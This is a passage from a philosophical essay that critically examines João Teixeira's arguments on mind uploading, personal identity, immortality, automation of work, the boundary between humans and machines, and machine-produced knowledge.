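Locke's own case differs from the one Teixeira describes. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body with the consciousness of the prince's past. Locke says the resulting man is the same person as the prince because he is conscious of the prince's actions as his own. Locke's test already includes this sense of ownership, so Teixeira's objection largely doesn't apply to it.

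The exchange of memories is also less troubling than it looks. You would need some of your old memories to recognize the new ones as foreign, and the exchange has removed them. Presumably you would wake up, remember the other person's childhood and take it for your own. Teixeira needs a case in which you have the memories but don't feel that they are yours, and he gives no reason to expect that from a complete exchange.

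The regress is a better argument, but it applies equally to brains. Bethany's neurons also store information, and no neuron carries a label that makes its contents hers. If a self required such a label, she would never have had a self. She has had one, so something other than stored content must make her memories hers.

Bethany's memories may be hers because of how they work in her. When she remembers breaking a promise, she is the one who blushes and apologises. The memories need not describe whose they are, just as a thermostat controls the room it is in without containing any description of which room that is. But then the same memories would belong equally to a running emulation if they guided its behaviour. Another possibility is that life supplies what is missing, perhaps because memories belong to the body whose survival they serve. The regress argument then depends on the claim that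 consciousness rests on life, and adds little to it. The regress does establish that a file that isn't running is not a person, but few defenders of uploading would deny that.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggests instead that it might not matter whether the upload is Bethany. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body, and that both people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two people. Neither has a better claim to be him, so it seems that he is neither of them and no longer exists. Yet if only one transplant had succeeded, we would say that he had survived. Parfit thinks a second success cannot make the outcome as bad as death. He concludes that what matters in survival is that someone continues your memories, intentions and character, whether or not that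 person is you.

If Parfit is right, Teixeira could be right about identity and Bethany could still have what she wanted from survival. Kurzweil could also avoid the problem of copies in two places by dropping the claim that they are all the same person. But Parfit's answer helps Bethany only if the upload is conscious, because an unconscious machine with her memories would continue nothing she cares about. And many people who accept his reasoning in the abstract would still refuse to enter a scanner that destroyed their brain, even if it made a perfect copy.

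### Would anyone want to live for ever?

Finally, Teixeira argues that life loses its meaning without an end. In his view, we try to live with dignity and decide what is important because life is short and we do not know when it will stop. He considers an infinite or extremely long life incompatible with having values and priorities, and concludes that immortality "could never be a fact, but only a wish".

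The conclusion does not follow. If he is right about meaning, immortality would be bad to have, but people can build things that are bad to have. The argument is also not specific to computers, since it would apply equally to a body that medicine kept from aging. An upload might not be immortal anyway. Machines break down and companies go bankrupt, so an uploaded Bethany would know as little as the rest of us about when her life would end.

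The argument has more force when it is about what is worth wanting. The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a more careful version in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He argued that a person has reason to go on living because of the projects she cares about. In an endless life, she would eventually run out of these projects and become bored, or replace them so completely that the distant future would no longer be hers in the way she had hoped. This is a serious worry about living forever, but a much weaker one about living an extra two hundred years, and Teixeira does not explain when a long life becomes too long. People also set priorities for reasons that have little to do with dying, as parents do because their children will soon grow up.

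Teixeira is more persuasive about why a teenager would want to be uploaded. He thinks Bethany is running away from climate change, epidemics and a world in which algorithms have made human work almost worthless. Uploading would be a poor escape even if it worked perfectly, because the computers running the upload would still be in that world and would need people there to maintain them.

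## Whether humans remain the measure of mind and knowledge

Machines could end the special position of humans even if uploading never works. On the jacket of the 2010 book, Teixeira predicted that androids and cyborgs would change philosophical ideas of knowledge and science. His arguments about this are in other texts written between 2006 and 2020.

"The end of the human" can mean that machines do most things better than people, that the line between people and machines no longer matters, or that something can count as knowledge even if no human understands it. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a pocket calculator does long division better than anyone, but nobody takes it for a person. A man with an artificial heart is partly a machine without being better than other people at anything.

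### Machines that outperform people

In *O pesadelo de Descartes* (2018), Teixeira says that feeling redundant next to machines is one of our greatest fears. He finds this fear historically odd. He says medieval people worked only part of the week and half the year and would have been glad to work less, whereas politicians now win elections by promising jobs.

Teixeira expects the machine that outdoes us to be a network service rather than a robot with a mind of its own. A few companies will supply artificial intelligence as others supply water and electricity. Everyone who uses the internet contributes to it, often unknowingly. When you click on pictures of petrol stations to prove to a website that you are not a robot, you are also training Google's AI to recognise them.

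Information about water is relevant to a thirsty animal because the animal needs water. A computer has no needs, so nothing is relevant to it in this way. According to Teixeira, the new artificial intelligence gets relevance from its users instead, by recording what they search for, click on and repeat. He calls the resulting store the "global connectome", after the term for the set of connections between a brain's neurons, and says that this store of human behaviour is becoming an intelligence far superior to ours.

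He goes too far when he adds that frequent use makes information likely to be true. Millions of people can share a false rumour, and later in the book he complains that people trust the most visited links.

Teixeira expects machines to reorganise work rather than end it, much as electricity replaced lamplighting jobs with jobs for electricians. Machines break down, so someone has to watch them, like the attendant beside a car park's automatic barriers. Human labour is often cheaper than a robot, and investors will not scrap the factories and roads they have already paid for. But he thinks the "era of work" is ending, because jobs will become a series of temporary tasks and people will no longer define themselves by their work.

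He also made a much darker forecast, that in the coming years half of those able to work would never have an occupation. He cited a 2013 Oxford study as showing that half of the world's jobs could be automated within twenty years. But the study, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, put 47 per cent of jobs in the United States at high risk of automation and did not estimate how many would disappear.

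The milder view has held up better so far. Unemployment in the United States has stayed low since Teixeira wrote, except in the pandemic year of 2020. But the United States is one rich country, and he was writing about the whole world.

Teixeira's advice to schools fits badly with the rest of the book. He wanted them to prioritize the logic of programming as one of the main remedies for unemployment in the following decades. Yet he also states that computers already write most of their own programs. If so, learning to program is unlikely to protect workers from automation.

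### The line between people and machines

People may want a human to do a job even where a machine does it better. Teixeira thinks we would hardly accept the diagnosis of an incurable disease from a machine, because a human doctor, who may know less, can shake our hand and encourage us to keep fighting. He thinks we would also reject a mechanical judge, however incorruptible, because its efficiency would mark it as outside our lineage. He is predicting what people will accept, and does not argue that they would be right to refuse the machine. A patient could sensibly want a machine to make the diagnosis and a doctor to deliver it.

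Teixeira has little sympathy for people who defend the line between humans and machines for its own sake. Lucia Santaella discussed his views in a chapter of the volume for his sixtieth birthday. As Fagundes and Ferraz summarise it, he holds that attempts to separate humans from cyborgs and robots have always gone together with attempts to reject them, and that this has never stopped artificial intelligence from advancing. According to Machado and Santos Sobrinho, he thinks the line will not last because mind and consciousness are not exclusive to living beings. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 view that life is the basis of consciousness.

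Teixeira is harsher in the 2018 book, where he compares humanities scholars who attack technology with xenophobes who reject immigrants. He sees in their attacks a religious esteem for the human species and a bad inference, that because we are unique we are special, and therefore unsurpassable. He is right that the inference is bad, since the cheetah is also unique and an ordinary car can outrun it. He suspects a similar vanity, about ourselves as individuals, in the outcry over personal data, because the data might show that our secret desires are the same as everyone else's.

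A distinction between humans and machines can be real even if people have a bad motive for drawing it. Parents distinguish children from adults without rejecting them. Teixeira himself distinguishes machines from people when he writes that an autonomous machine acts without motives or feelings, has no free will and so is not a moral agent. That leaves it unclear who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone. Near the end of the book, however, he calls it naive to believe that people have free will. If they don't, only motives and feelings distinguish them from the car.

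In an earlier article, *Inteligência Híbrida* (2006), Teixeira and Guimarães suggest a way to resolve this. They call brains and computers "ontologically different", meaning different in their basic nature. They say we could not understand the thoughts of a thinking computer, just as Wittgenstein said we could not understand a lion that could talk. But they also argue that people absorb tools into their own thinking, so a person working closely with a computer has a new, "hybrid" intelligence. On this view, brains and computers remain different kinds of thing, but it becomes harder to say where a person's thinking stops and the tool's work begins.

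Four years before *A mente pós-evolutiva*, Teixeira and Guimarães already called this union "parabiosis". They avoided "symbiosis" because it would imply that the machine takes an active part on its own initiative, which they said it does not. But elsewhere in the article they said that machines can perform autonomous and partly active functions, so even then "parabiosis" did not fit perfectly.

The 2015 book, *O cérebro e o robô*, raises the hardest case, a human brain grown in a laboratory. Camargo (2014), in *Reflexões sobre o biológico e o artificial*, reports that Teixeira asked whether such a brain could count as a person and whether we could grant it citizenship and civil rights. If the brain could suffer, that would be reason enough not to hurt it. It might still be unable to vote, because voting requires some grasp of what the choice is about, and a brain that had never had a body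 or a conversation might have none. Neither answer depends on whether the brain is natural or artificial. According to Fagundes and Ferraz, Monica Aiub, another contributor to the birthday volume, warned that old social prejudices could turn against artificial intelligences. In that case, people might refuse to ask about suffering at all.

### Science without human understanding

In the 2018 chapter "A pos-ciência" ("Post-science"), Teixeira argues that knowledge no longer requires a human mind. He begins with a crisis in physics. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, is mathematically coherent but requires more dimensions than anyone has observed, and no accelerator has enough energy to look for them. Physicists therefore cannot test the theory, although testing was what set science apart from other kinds of knowledge.

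According to Teixeira, this crisis led to the idea that human cognition had reached its limit. Evolution fitted the brain for practical tasks in a hostile world, not for quantum mechanics or a ninth dimension. Meanwhile, sensors all over the planet collect data, and computers find correlations in them. He cites Chris Anderson's *Wired* essay "The End of Theory", which argues that with enough data scientists no longer need models or theories. Teixeira calls the result "post-science", in which machines produce knowledge and no brain is needed to make or store it.

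String theory is a poor example for this argument. Physicists cannot test it because they lack a powerful enough accelerator, and a computer would not solve that problem. Searching for correlations would not help either, since nobody has data from the extra dimensions. People also came up with string theory, which would be surprising if their brains could not cope with such things. Teixeira also exaggerates when he says in the introduction that there are no more scientific discoveries. Physicists had announced the first detection of gravitational waves only two years earlier.

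Teixeira is more convincing about the trend towards research by machines, which he welcomes only with reservations. In 2006, he and Guimarães had written that humans were no longer the only ones actively turning data into knowledge, but their main example was a Google search, which only matched spellings and left the user to judge the results. By 2018, Teixeira expected computers to do most scientific research within decades. He also insisted that understanding is as important as experimental testing. He feared that without understanding, people could slip back into a kind of animism, a magical picture of nature with machines in the leading role.

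One of his reasons is practical. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate programs, keeps those that work best, varies them and repeats the process. The resulting program may be very efficient but unreadable, so nobody knows how to repair it when it fails. His everyday example is the technician who tells you to switch the router off and on again, which works even though you have no idea why.

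Machine-made knowledge need not be so opaque. Suppose an AI system proved a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and all they had to do was verify, simplify and clarify the proof.

This would support Teixeira's claim that people need not be the source of knowledge, but it would not be post-science as he describes it. A proof gives people reasons they can follow step by step, rather than a correlation in a mass of data.

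The mathematicians' three tasks also differ in how much they need people. Software such as the proof checker Lean can do much of the verifying, confirming that each step follows from the earlier ones even if nobody understands the whole proof. Mathematicians have long accepted the four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, although part of its proof is a computer check too long to do by hand. Someone still has to make sure that the software checked the statement people meant to prove. There would also be little point in simplifying and clarifying a proof if nobody wanted to understand it. Human understanding is therefore no longer always the test of whether a result is correct, but it is still a large part of what people want from mathematics.

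### Everyday psychology

In his 2020 article on the philosophy of mind, Teixeira gives ordinary human ways of thinking a much larger role. He wants work on the mind-brain problem to focus on everyday, or folk, psychology, which he considers robust although it is full of contradictions. For example, people think consciousness has no effect on the physical world, yet they also believe it causes their ulcers.

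In traditional logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a theory that contains one is useless. Teixeira replies that everyday psychology is "paraconsistent", meaning it can contain contradictions without implying every claim. He calls it a false theory whose consequences are true.

In 2018 he had said the same of common sense and doubted that machines built on binary logic could reproduce it. But a computer can store two contradictory sentences as easily as two consistent ones, and programmers can write software that reasons with both. One of his examples of missing common sense was a robot that might email Bach, but current chatbots can correctly say that Bach is dead.

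In 2020, Teixeira proposed that cognitive scientists should study the mind-brain problem as human behaviour, by asking when and why people come to think that the mind is separate from the brain. He compares philosophers who try to solve the problem directly to a psychiatrist who talks to a patient's demons instead of finding out when the patient sees them. He adds that scientists cannot avoid human-centred language, even when they describe a Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer.

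This keeps a human standard for describing minds. If people can only ask whether a machine "believes" or "understands" something, they are judging it by concepts they developed for one another. Nivaldo Machado made a similar argument in the birthday volume. According to Machado and Santos Sobrinho, he expects mental vocabulary to survive in a posthuman world because it lets humans, robots and cyborgs communicate efficiently.

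It does not make humans the standard of knowledge, though. We cannot help seeing the sun rise, but that does not settle any question in astronomy. Teixeira himself says that everyday psychology is false, and he treats it as something for scientists to explain. Nothing in the article rules out a machine finding the explanation.

### Public control of technology

Teixeira's practical conclusions depend more on who makes decisions about technology than on who is more intelligent. According to Camargo, Teixeira complains in the 2015 book that inventions have so far been imposed on us and that we have accepted them passively. He wants public debate before some technologies spread, and democratic intervention in their future course. He also asks whether enhancements will be available to everyone or only to privileged groups. Teixeira and Guimarães had already called unequal access the main ethical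 problem of hybrid intelligence. They feared new discrimination against people without access to it, and pointed out that some Brazilians already had trouble using an electronic voting machine.

By 2018 Teixeira sounded much less hopeful. He wrote that being for or against technology no longer made any difference, because it had already run us over, and that laws on personal data had come after companies and states had taken the data. This doesn't refute his earlier proposal, because if control fails by coming too late, that is a reason to hold the debate sooner. But a technology is hard to debate before anyone knows how people will use it. Teixeira himself says that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an invention in advance, so a single early debate would not be enough.

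According to Camargo, Teixeira also asks whether the digital cloning of people should be banned, as biological cloning was. The comparison helps only in part, because one strong reason against cloning a baby is the risk of serious defects, and a digital copy could be harmed in a similar way only if it can feel. If it can, its owner could run it without rest, duplicate it or delete it, which would be a stronger reason for a ban than any that applies to a cloned child. If it feels nothing, it is closer to the digital friends Teixeira imagined in 2018, programs that imitate the dead so that their families can keep talking to them. For those, requiring the person's consent before death might be enough.
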